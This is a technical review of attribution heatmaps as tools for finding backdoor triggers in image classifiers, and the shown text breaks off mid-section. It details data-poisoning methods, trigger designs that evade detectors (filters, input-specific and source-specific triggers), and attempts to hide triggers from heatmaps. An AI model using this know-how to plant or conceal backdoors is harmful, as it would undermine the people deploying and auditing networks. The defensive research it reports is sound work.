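# Saliency and attribution methods as detectors of neural network trojans

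## Trojans, attribution maps and four meanings of detection

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. An image classifier with a trojan sorts ordinary photographs correctly, but it assigns any photograph that contains, say, a small yellow square to a target class that the attacker chose in advance. Companies outsource training, download finished networks from public repositories and collect training data from the open web, and each practice gives outsiders a chance to plant a trojan. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a multi-year program on the problem. Its test teams built 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

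An attribution method scores each part of a network's input by how much it contributed to a given output. Laid over an image, the scores form an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map. A trigger is by design the part of the input that decides the output, so a good map should highlight it. Researchers have therefore used attribution maps to search for triggers, and have used triggers whose position they already knew to grade attribution methods. What either kind of work can show about a hidden behavior that nobody has yet described depends on what the person running the method has to start with, and the word "detection" covers several quite different starting points.

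### Planting a trojan

The usual way to plant a trojan is data poisoning: the attacker adds altered examples to the training set and lets ordinary training do the rest. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration on image classifiers. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a trigger on each copy, gave the copies whatever labels they wanted the trigger to produce, and retrained the network on the mixture. In the notation of Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, with the pattern written as D, stamping turns a clean image x into a triggered image x':

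x' = (1 − M)·x + M·D

The mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pattern D replaces the image where M is 1 and leaves it unchanged where M is 0. For a white square in the bottom right corner, M is 1 on the square's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and D is white on the square.

The training procedure need not change. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the training objective as the sum of the usual loss on the clean examples and the same loss on the poisoned ones. The network learns the correct classification from the first term and the trojan from the second. The poisoned share of the training set, known as the poisoning ratio, can be tiny. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added 57 pictures of faces with a particular pair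 of sunglasses to a training set of around 600,000, roughly one in 10,000. The network then classified more than 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the attacker's chosen person. An attacker with direct access to the network can also edit its weights or architecture, but poisoning is the most common method in the attack literature.

The attack success rate measures how well the planting worked. Guo and colleagues define it as the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class, counted only over images from other classes. Without this exclusion, on a test set with ten equally common classes, an accurate network with no trojan would put a tenth of the triggered images in the target class because they belong there. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set instead.

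Ordinary testing misses a trojan because the test set contains no triggers. On handwritten digits, the single-target trojans of Gu and colleagues raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points over a network without a trojan, and in some cases lowered it. The trojaned networks classified more than 99.9% of triggered digits as the attacker intended. The attacker has good reason to keep accuracy on clean images high, because a buyer would reject a network that failed an accuracy check.

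A trojaned network sometimes does noticeably worse on clean images than a trojan-free one. The same authors trained a traffic-sign network to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a picture of a bomb appeared on them. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87.1%, against 90.0% for the trojan-free version, and on speed-limit signs alone accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in one network, which lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points. But the buyer sees only the trojaned network, and without a trojan-free version for comparison cannot tell such a drop from mediocre training. Reese and colleagues describe a similar confusion in the TrojAI program, where false alarms were a major issue throughout, often because a detector had picked up plain misclassification.

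### Kinds of trigger

The square, the bomb and the sunglasses are all localized triggers, meaning patches that cover one small region of the image. Casper and colleagues used 64 × 64 pixel patches in 224 × 224 pixel images, poisoned one image in 3,000 for each patch, and reached success rates between 92% and 98%.

A blended trigger is a faint overlay. Chen and colleagues mixed a cartoon picture or random noise into the whole photograph. This is the stamping formula with M set to the blend ratio at every pixel. A low ratio hides the pattern from anyone inspecting the training data. A higher ratio activates the trojan more reliably, so the attacker can poison the training data at a low ratio and then raise it for the attack.

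Both kinds apply one fixed pattern to every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) instead trained a second network to generate a new pattern for each image. They penalized similar patterns to keep the triggers distinct, and added training examples that taught the classifier not to respond to a pattern made for another image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an image's own pattern triggered the backdoor 99.3% of the time, while the classifier still got 88.2% of images right when they carried a pattern made for a different image. A defender who isolates one of these triggers therefore cannot confirm it by pasting it onto other images.

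Filter and style triggers alter the whole image. TrojAI included Instagram-style color filters, such as a sepia tone, and *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes them as a more complicated attack than localized triggers because a filter changes every feature of the image. Casper and colleagues repainted images in the texture of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain, with success rates from 82% to 100%. Many detection methods look for a compact patch that flips the output, but a filter trigger has no such patch, and the correct heatmap for it would cover the entire image.

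Natural objects can serve as triggers without any editing of pixels. Casper and colleagues used an object detector to find training images that contained a fork, and relabeled some of them as cicadas. They did the same with apples, sandwiches and donuts. The success rates were much lower, from 31% to 43%, even though they poisoned twice as many images per trojan as they had for the patches. They suggest that these trojans may be the most realistic of the three types they planted, because any network trained on the same photographs will learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

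An attacker can also restrict a trigger to one source class, so that it works only on stop signs, for example. Poisoning images from just that class is not enough. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) stamped a trigger on 200 images from one traffic-sign class and found that it made the network assign 54.6% of images from all classes to the target class. It had the same effect on 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class, which suggests that the network had learned to recognize the trigger separately from the sign beneath it. To restrict the trigger to the source class, they added cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. When attack images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes.

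The attack success rate for a trojan of this kind has to be measured only on inputs from the source class, or the trojan will look like a failure. The trigger also causes the output only in combination with the object it sits on. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) reports that the second and third TrojAI rounds included a mix of trojans with one, two or all classes as sources. Other TrojAI triggers worked only in a certain position or color.

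### How attribution methods compute a map

Each of the following methods takes one image x and one class, normally the class the network predicted. f(x) denotes the network's score for that class.

The simplest map is the input gradient. For every pixel i it gives

|∂f/∂xᵢ|

which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, and this can differ from what the pixel contributes as it stands: if the network is already certain of its answer, even a decisive pixel may have a gradient near zero.

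Grad-CAM works deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which responds to one kind of feature at every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of f over all positions of grid k to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

ReLU(Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The software stretches the result to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) calls this a coarse localization map, and one can put a number on the coarseness. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last grid for an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 7 × 7 cells, so one cell stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The method is cheap and specific to a class, and it became the basis of several defenses that inspect incoming images for triggers.

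Integrated gradients collects gradients along a straight path from a baseline image b, often plain black, to the image x. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t·(x − b)) dt

and in practice the software approximates the integral with a few dozen steps. The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), so the map accounts for the full difference between the two outputs. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that the performance of the method depends on the choice of baseline. The formula shows one reason: where a pixel equals the baseline, the first factor is zero, and so is the score. A black trigger would get no credit at all against a black baseline, however strongly it drives the output.

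Occlusion uses no gradients. It covers a region R of the image with a plain window, records

f(x) − f(x with R covered)

and slides the window on by a fixed step until it has crossed the whole image. Regions whose removal lowers the score most come out as the most important. The size of the window limits how fine the map can be.

Surrogate methods approximate the network around x with a simpler model and read the scores off that model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into segments, makes many copies with random segments blanked out, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear model

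f ≈ w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ·zⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is blank, and where copies closer to the original count for more. The weight wⱼ is the score of segment j. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also works by hiding and revealing segments, but takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With n segments, and with f(S) for the network's score when only the segments in the set S are visible, segment j receives

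φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other segments. This is the average gain from revealing segment j, taken over every order in which one could reveal the segments. Fifty segments already give 2⁴⁹ such sets, about 560 trillion, so practical versions estimate the sum from a sample. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights on the copies that make the answer approach the Shapley value.

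The first three methods need access to the network's internals. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, but they require many queries. All of them need an input to explain, so, as Casper and colleagues note, a method that works from a dataset cannot discover a trojan unless the dataset already contains the trigger.

### Four tasks that share a name

Surveys classify the defenses in ways that partly obscure this requirement. Guo and colleagues divide them by whether the defender examines the incoming data, the finished model or the training set. Abbasi and colleagues list the defender's goals, including estimating "the trigger or its support region". That goal covers both locating the trigger in an image that contains it and reconstructing the trigger without having seen it. For attribution methods, it is more useful to divide the defenses by what the user already has.

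| Task | What the user must already have | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the trigger | The trojaned model and an input known to contain the trigger; to score the answer, also the trigger's true position | A region of that input |
| Flagging a triggered input at run time | The deployed model, the input in question and usually some clean inputs | A yes or no for each input |
| Whole-model detection | The model and, in the usual set-up, a few clean inputs; for many detectors also other models labeled clean or trojaned | A yes or no, or a probability, for the model |
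| Recovering an unknown trigger | The model, usually some clean inputs, and an assumption about the trigger's form | A candidate trigger |

Locating the trigger is mainly a way to test attribution methods. When a photograph is stamped with the trigger, the experimenter knows which pixels caused the output and therefore what a correct heatmap should show, which isn't known for ordinary photographs. Lin and colleagues built their evaluation on this idea. The task is of little use as a defense by itself, because anyone who can do it already knows that the model has a trojan and has a working example of the trigger.

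At run time the defender knows less, but the attacker has to present the trigger to activate the trojan, which gives the defender evidence to examine. A heatmap has a hottest region on clean images too (on a clean photograph of a harvester, a good map highlights the harvester), so run-time defenses also paste the suspect region onto clean images and check whether those change class as well. Nguyen and Tran observe that this check relies on a trigger that works on every image, so input-specific triggers defeat it. A trigger restricted to one source class can also defeat it. The detector must also be fast, because it sits in front of the classifier. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to decide safely and promptly even with a trigger in view.

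Whole-model detection takes place before deployment, when the defender has no triggered input to examine. TrojAI set its task this way, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes the benchmark as supplying a small set of clean samples with each model. The first image round also came with 1,000 models for training detectors and 100 for testing them, so a detector could learn from hundreds of trojans that the same process had produced. Someone who has downloaded a single network normally has no such collection. Even a correct verdict doesn't identify the trigger or the inputs on which the model will fail.

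Most methods for recovering an unknown trigger search for one by optimization, which is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, an early method that Nguyen and Tran summarize, computes the smallest pattern for each class that moves every clean image into that class. It flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small pattern. The search assumes that the trigger is compact and works on any image. Feature synthesis is the broader term for constructing new inputs that elicit a chosen behavior, and it does not require a dataset that contains the trigger.

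A pattern that produces the target class may not be the planted trigger. An optimizer can also find adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause errors, in a network that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call adversarial examples and planted triggers behaviorally very similar. A fair test of recovery therefore needs a trigger that the organizers know but the entrants do not. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used four secret natural-object triggers and let entrants search for them by any method.

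## Defenses that use heatmaps to catch triggered inputs

A defense that runs alongside a deployed classifier can examine the trigger when an attacker submits an input containing it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) described an early defense of this kind, and several later ones reuse its parts. It was designed to catch any attack in which a small object added to an image determines the classifier's output, whatever else the image shows. The object might be a trojan trigger or an adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a network nobody has tampered with. In both cases, the object would have the same effect in another image. SentiNet therefore uses Grad-CAM to find the region containing the object, then tests whether that region has the same effect when moved to other images.

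### Finding the suspect region

SentiNet takes the class y that the network predicts for an incoming image and looks for other classes the image might contain. It uses selective search, a segmentation algorithm, to split the image into regions along its edges and patterns. The network classifies each region separately, and SentiNet keeps the two most confident predictions other than y. Chou and colleagues chose two because photographs in the ImageNet dataset show about 1.5 classes on average. If the image is a face with a trigger on it, some region should contain the face without the trigger, and the network should then recognize the person.

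Grad-CAM next computes a heatmap for y. SentiNet turns it into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum intensity, a low threshold. In an example from a face-recognition network, the mask covered both the trigger and the face. To narrow the mask, SentiNet computes one for each of the competing classes and subtracts each from the mask for y. This removes regions that support both the true class and the target class, ideally leaving only the trigger. SentiNet keeps the original mask and the masks produced by subtraction as candidates.

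### Pasting the region onto clean images

Heatmaps also highlight regions of clean images, so SentiNet cuts out each candidate region, pastes it onto a set of clean images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many of them the network now assigns to y. A trigger should switch most of them to y, while an ordinary detail of a photograph should switch few.

The size of the region can distort this count, because a cut-out that covers half of the picture hides what was there and will change many predictions regardless of what it shows. As a control, SentiNet repeats the pasting with the region's content replaced by an inert pattern, normally random noise, and records the network's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the region isn't hiding much, and its content must have caused any conversions in the first test.

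SentiNet computes two numbers for each input, the count of converted images and the average confidence under the inert pattern. Triggered inputs tend to score high on both. Because the defender has no examples of attacks from which to learn a boundary, SentiNet computes the same two numbers for clean images and fits a curve along the outer edge of those points. It flags any input that lies beyond the curve by more than a threshold distance, which it sets using the clean images that also fall outside the curve.

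Chou and colleagues tried this on two trojaned networks and one untampered network:

| Network | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, trojaned | Square trigger; noise as the inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Face recognition, trojaned | Square trigger; checkerboard as the inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, trojaned | Yellow flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 86.9% |
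| ImageNet, untampered | One adversarial patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, untampered | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, untampered | Printed patch, filmed | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet caught an average of 96.22% of attacks (the true positive rate) and passed 95.36% of clean inputs (the true negative rate). These are the means of the first five rows, so the face network counts twice and two of the five rows involve no trojan. If each trojaned network counts once, the averages are 92.1% and about 93%, but the results for the two networks differ greatly. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on traffic signs to a coarser heatmap, whose mask includes parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

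The filmed test used a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The patch fooled the undefended network in all 541 frames that showed it. With SentiNet and a majority vote over every ten frames, the system would classify the whole clean video correctly and reject the attacked one. SentiNet's authors estimate that it takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation, which they consider too slow for driving.

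### How much of the work the pasting does

SentiNet uses the heatmap only to select what to paste. Both of its numbers come from the results of the pasting, and it uses them to decide whether to raise an alarm. A poor heatmap can still make it miss a trigger. Chou and colleagues did not measure the effects of the heatmap and the pasting separately. The best evidence on how much each contributes comes from a different defense, which Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) presented in *MISA*.

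MISA keeps the pasting test and adds a check on the attribution map. The name refers to misattribution, meaning that the map of a triggered input has high scores in places where the maps of clean images rarely do. The defender trains a one-class support vector machine on the maps of a set of clean images. This classifier learns the range of those maps and labels anything outside it an outlier. The experiments used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for deep networks, to compute the maps. When the map of a new input is an outlier, MISA extracts the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the mean and pastes them onto 100 clean images from other classes. It raises an alarm if the network then assigns at least half of these images to the class it predicted for the new input.

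Kiourti and colleagues trained 409 trojaned networks on four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. MISA detected 97% of triggered inputs when the network had one fixed trigger, and 98.7% when the attacker had varied the trigger's pattern and position. The area under the ROC curve was 96%, where 50% corresponds to guessing and 100% to perfect separation. MISA also raised false alarms on 15.5% and 13.8% of clean inputs, respectively. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, a 15% rate means about 150 false alarms for every triggered input.

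STRIP, a run-time detector that uses no heatmap, was tested as a comparison for MISA. STRIP blends the whole input with clean images and flags the input if the predictions hardly vary. At its default setting, it gave false alarms on at most 3% of clean inputs, but on traffic signs it caught only 26% of inputs with a fixed trigger. Blending can weaken the trigger, whereas MISA transfers the extracted pixels intact.

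MISA's outlier detector was set so that it could reject up to 70% of clean maps, leaving the pasting test to clear them. Leaving out the pasting test therefore raised false alarms to about 71% on all four datasets. The reverse experiment, on 23 traffic-sign networks, is more informative. With the outlier detector switched off and every input sent straight to the pasting test, MISA caught 99.4% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on 19.1% of clean ones. The complete system caught 97.8%, with 12.7% false alarms. Most of the ability to tell triggered inputs from clean ones therefore comes from the pasting test, and the outlier detector mainly reduces false alarms.

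The test's input still depends on the quality of the heatmap. When Kiourti and colleagues replaced DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM for one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, the share of triggered inputs caught fell from 100% to 70.7%. The Grad-CAM version also lacked the outlier detector, but that detector can only suppress alarms, so removing it should, if anything, have raised the share caught. The coarser map is therefore the likely cause. The result comes from a single network, but it fits Chou and colleagues' explanation for the stop signs.

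### Removing the region instead of testing it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs every input instead of raising alarms, since a self-driving car can't simply discard a suspicious sign. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, covers the hottest region with a gray box, fills the box with plausible content and passes the result to the network for classification.

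Filling the removed region matters because removal alone lowered the network's accuracy by as much as 10%. Doan and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to fill it. The generator fills in randomly placed boxes, while two other networks learn to distinguish its pictures from real ones, one using the whole image and the other using the filled part. This training needs clean images but no labels.

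The defender must also decide how high a region's heatmap intensity has to be before Februus removes it. Doan and colleagues chose the threshold that removed as much as possible while lowering accuracy on clean images by less than 2%. The resulting thresholds were 0.5 to 0.8 of the maximum intensity, far above SentiNet's 0.15. SentiNet can include some of the surrounding picture in its pasting test, but Februus has to reconstruct whatever it removes from a clean image.

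The triggers were a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. Each worked on 100% of inputs before the repair. The repair reduced the attack success rate to 0.25% on CIFAR-10, 0.12% on Belgian traffic signs, and zero on German traffic signs and on faces. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on faces and by 1.65 points on German signs, the largest loss. The system added 6 to 30 milliseconds per image, while Doan and colleagues timed SentiNet at about 23 seconds on the same task.

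An independent attempt to reproduce the method gave a much worse picture. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, reimplemented Februus from the published code as a baseline for their own defenses. Two of their datasets overlap with the original ones:

| Dataset | Tested by | Attack success after repair (patch triggers) | Accuracy lost on clean inputs |
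|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Doan and colleagues | 0.25% | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Do and colleagues | 12.6% | 49.2 points |
| German traffic signs | Doan and colleagues | 0.0% | 1.7 points |
| German traffic signs | Do and colleagues | 21.0% | 35.3 points |

The published code had no script for training the generative network, so Do and colleagues filled the masked regions with a standard routine from the OpenCV image library instead. They also used different classifiers than the original, and their patch attack had 20 different random patches instead of a single trigger. The cruder filling probably explains much of the lost accuracy. It explains the surviving attacks less well, because almost any filling should destroy a trigger that the mask covers.

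Do and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the layer from which Grad-CAM takes its feature maps and on the threshold for the mask. A higher threshold masked smaller areas, which did less harm to clean images but let more attacks through. Later layers usually gave broader masks, which stopped more attacks but did more harm to clean images. Do and colleagues chose the combination that restored the most correct answers under the patch attack and used it for all other attacks too. A real defender could not tune the method this way, because clean images can only be used to measure how much harm a mask does, and checking whether it covers the trigger requires triggered images.

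The reimplementation of Februus lowered accuracy by 33 points on CIFAR-10 and 42 on German traffic signs, even on networks with no trojan. The hottest region of a clean image is usually the object the network has to recognize, and Februus has no pasting test to check whether the region is harmless before removing it. The original results suggest that filling in the removed region well can largely prevent this loss of accuracy, at least on these datasets and with well-chosen settings.

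### Grad-CAM as a way to narrow the search

*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) concludes that defenders shouldn't use a fixed threshold on a Grad-CAM heatmap to define the trigger. If the threshold is too high, the mask misses part of the trigger, and if it is too low, the mask includes a large piece of the clean image. The right value depends on the size of the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. The paper adds that Grad-CAM does not always capture the whole of an influential object.

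Zhou and colleagues' method keeps the positions in a Grad-CAM heatmap that exceed 70% of its maximum, draws a rectangle around them and enlarges it. The rectangle only has to contain the trigger, because an evolutionary algorithm then searches inside it for the smallest part of the image that still strongly influences the prediction. The algorithm repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps those that score better. The method then gives the final candidate a pasting test like SentiNet's. Zhou and colleagues say the method would also work without Grad-CAM, which they use to save time.

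The rough first step makes the threshold less critical, but the search can still fail if Grad-CAM puts the rectangle in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues tested detection only with visible patches, on the grounds that distance, camera angle and lighting can destroy a subtler trigger in the physical world. This argument is weaker for images that reach the classifier as files, since an attacker can then submit the exact pixels.

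### Attempts to hide the trigger from the heatmap

An attacker who knows about the defense may look for a trigger that fools the classifier without showing up on the heatmap. Chou and colleagues tested this with adversarial patches on an untampered network. Changes confined to the patch could shrink its heatmap, but the patch then fooled the classifier less often. When they optimized patches for both aims, the best compromise achieved both in only about 10% of cases on average. The researchers also could not move the heatmap to another part of the image by changing the patch alone. Changes to the entire image could produce almost any heatmap, but the researchers excluded these from the outset because an attacker using a sticker cannot control the whole scene.

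A trojan attacker may also control the training, and can then penalize the network for showing the trigger on its heatmaps. Doan and colleagues tried this on Belgian traffic signs. A weak penalty had little or no effect on trigger removal. A strong penalty reduced the network's accuracy and the attack success rate, and average confidence dropped below 20%, which should itself make a buyer suspicious. They also found that noise over the whole image could mislead Grad-CAM, but noise strong enough to do so also stopped the trigger from working.

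Both sets of experiments show the same trade-off, which makes it more credible. Still, the designers of each defense tested it themselves, and a few failed attacks can't rule out a better one. Kiourti and colleagues argue that MISA would resist similar attacks because the trigger has to dominate the output on any image, but they left the experiments to future work.

### Triggers other than small patches

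The defenses described so far are suited to a localized trigger that works on any image. The attacker chooses both properties, and the defenses become less effective when the trigger is more spread out or works on fewer images.

Large triggers are the mildest problem for these defenses. When a Post-it trigger covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, Februus still held the attack success rate to 1.93%, but accuracy on the repaired images fell to 80.6% because so much of the sign was missing. Accuracy began to decline once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image. SentiNet's control test also becomes unreliable with large regions. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35% of the input could escape detection while the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. They also note that a patch designed to make a network classify an image as a toaster has the same effect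 as a large enough photograph of a real toaster, so at that size it is unclear what counts as an attack.

A trigger that changes the whole image leaves no distinct region for a heatmap to find. In Do and colleagues' reimplementation of Februus, triggers that blend a photograph into the image still succeeded more than 92% of the time on all four datasets. Triggers that slightly warp the image succeeded 70% to 99% of the time, and Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers succeeded 50% to 100% of the time.

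MISA gets further by moving the analysis into the network. It first applies its test to the pixels. If this finds nothing, it computes attributions for the activations of a hidden layer, extracts the high-scoring activations and pastes them into the same layer while the network processes clean images. It then continues through the later layers until one of them gives an alarm. Kiourti and colleagues report the share of triggered inputs caught in each way:

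| Trigger | From pixels | From hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the center of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Pattern spread over the image | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth, low-contrast pattern | 0.0% | 98.8% |

The first column better shows what a heatmap over the image can do. Such a heatmap is close to useless for filters and smooth patterns, and it misses about a third of the triggers that sit on top of the main object. The gains in the second column came with more false alarms, which rose from 2.8% to 14.7% of inputs on networks without a trojan, partly because a clean image now has to pass the test at every layer. Detection also varies greatly by layer. On 23 traffic-sign networks, testing layer 12 alone caught 98.9%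 of triggered inputs, while testing layer 20 alone caught 0.2%. When the alarm comes from a hidden layer, the evidence is a set of activations, so the user can't see which feature of the picture is responsible.

Do and colleagues cleaned the whole image without using attribution. One of their filters is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image and rebuilds it. Compression discards fine detail, usually including the trigger. The other filter is trained to remove triggers while a second network generates ones that fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder reduced the attack success rate to 10.5% for blended photographs, 3.1% for input-specific triggers and 4.0% for warping, but it lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 7 to 8 points. The adversarially trained filter reduced the success rates to 2.0%, 5.3% and 1.2%, respectively, and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points.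 On German traffic signs, neither filter lowered clean accuracy by as much as one point.

These filters can also be used to detect triggered inputs. The system compares the network's predictions before and after filtering and rejects the input if they differ. Accepted inputs keep their original prediction, so filtering no longer lowers accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the compressing version rejected 11% to 12% of clean images. The filters fail to restore the correct prediction when the trigger is very large. With a 23 × 23 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 image, the compressing filter held the attack's success rate to 7.2%, but accuracy was 78 percentage points lower than on clean images because most of the original image was gone.

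*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) returns to removing individual regions, for a defender who can only query the classifier. Its method, TRIM, splits the input into segments with a general-purpose segmentation model and replaces one segment at a time with generated content, using the image generator Stable Diffusion for large images. TRIM marks a segment as suspect if replacing it changes the classifier's answer, then combines the suspect segments and repairs them together. This is in effect occlusion, except that TRIM fills image segments with plausible content rather than covering a sliding square with a plain patch.

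Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on blended, sparse and input-specific triggers, and on triggers of different sizes. In the best case, TRIM reduced the attack success rate to 1.16%, and the highest accuracy on clean inputs was 87.87%. Like Februus, TRIM has to distinguish the trigger from the main object, because replacing either can change the model's answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore skip segments above a certain area, assuming that these show the object or the background. As a result, TRIM can repair an image whose trigger covers the whole picture only if a smaller segment contains enough of the trigger to change the answer.

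TRIM also has difficulty with several triggers in one image. According to the TRIM paper, if one trigger dominates, the method overlooks a weaker one because removing it doesn't change the model's answer. By the same logic, TRIM would miss two equally strong triggers for the same target class, since the answer stays the same whichever one it removes. Heatmaps have an advantage here. In SentiNet's test with two adversarial patches, the Grad-CAM masks covered substantial parts of both 97.4% of the time.

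Triggers restricted to certain source classes are hard to catch for a different reason. They may be small and easy to locate, yet fail the pasting test. Doan and colleagues trained a face-recognition network whose trigger was meant to work on 50 of 170 people. It worked on 98% of pictures of those people and on up to 17.7% of pictures of the others. Even if a defense extracted this trigger perfectly and pasted it onto faces drawn evenly from all 170 people, it would convert at most about 41% of them, below the 50% that MISA requires for an alarm. Februus has no such requirement and reduced the success rate on the intended people to 15.2%, compared with near zero for the other triggers it was tested on. Doan and colleagues could have lowered the 15.2% rate only by giving up accuracy.

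All of these defenses also need the trigger to be in the image they inspect, so a month without alarms is no evidence that the network is free of trojans. If the extracted region is accurate, the first attack they catch can help the defender considerably. Zhou and colleagues use the region to repair the network, retraining it on images that carry the recovered trigger until it stops responding to the trigger.

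## Tests that score heatmaps against a known trigger

The run-time defenses rely on a heatmap that covers the trigger, but their results depend as much on the pasting or filling step as on the heatmap. Several groups have therefore tested the heatmap separately. They plant a trojan in a network, stamp its trigger on a test image, compute an attribution heatmap for the network's output, and compare it with the trigger's region.

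When there is no planted trigger, researchers usually grade a heatmap by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that these scores depend on how large the deleted pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. Deletion can also produce images unlike any in the training set, and confidence may fall for that reason alone. With a planted trigger, the experimenter has the original image and can restore the exact pixels that the trigger covered.

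### How scores can disagree

Different ways of scoring a heatmap against a known trigger can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a 224 × 224 pixel image contains a 40 × 40 pixel trigger, and two methods each highlight one solid square. The first square is 60 × 60 pixels and contains the whole trigger. The second is 30 × 30 pixels and lies inside the trigger.

Intersection over union divides the area shared by the trigger and the highlighted region by the total area they cover. For a 1,600-pixel trigger, a highlighted square of 3,600 pixels that contains the whole trigger scores 1,600/3,600, or 0.44, and a 900-pixel square inside the trigger scores 900/1,600, or 0.56. A replacement test instead fills the highlighted region with pixels from the original photograph and checks whether the network returns to the correct class. Filling the large square removes the whole trigger.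 Filling the small one leaves 700 of the trigger's pixels in place, and these may still activate the trojan.

Other scores compare the map with the trigger mask, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, using measures such as the Pearson correlation over all pixels or the average absolute difference per pixel. The last column below shows how a blank map, which highlights nothing, would score.

| Score | 60 × 60 square | 30 × 30 square | Blank map |
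|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Correlation with the mask | 0.65 | 0.74 | undefined |
| Average difference from the mask (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| Share of the trigger covered | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Trigger pixels left after replacement | 0 | 700 | 1,600 |

The first three scores favor the small square and the last two favor the large one. By average difference, the large square is worse than no map at all, even though it removes the trigger. The appropriate score depends on the purpose. A defense that repairs images needs the large square, while someone who only wants the trigger's rough location could use either.

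Replacement tests are also flawed, because a region that covers the entire image passes perfectly. Replacing it restores the original photograph, but the region doesn't locate the trigger.

### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted trojans in 36 ImageNet classifiers that used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet architecture. Half had one target class and a grayscale square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and appeared in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 each had eight target classes, with eight triggers that differed in texture, color or shape. For each network, the researchers drew 100 photographs and kept those it classified correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it.

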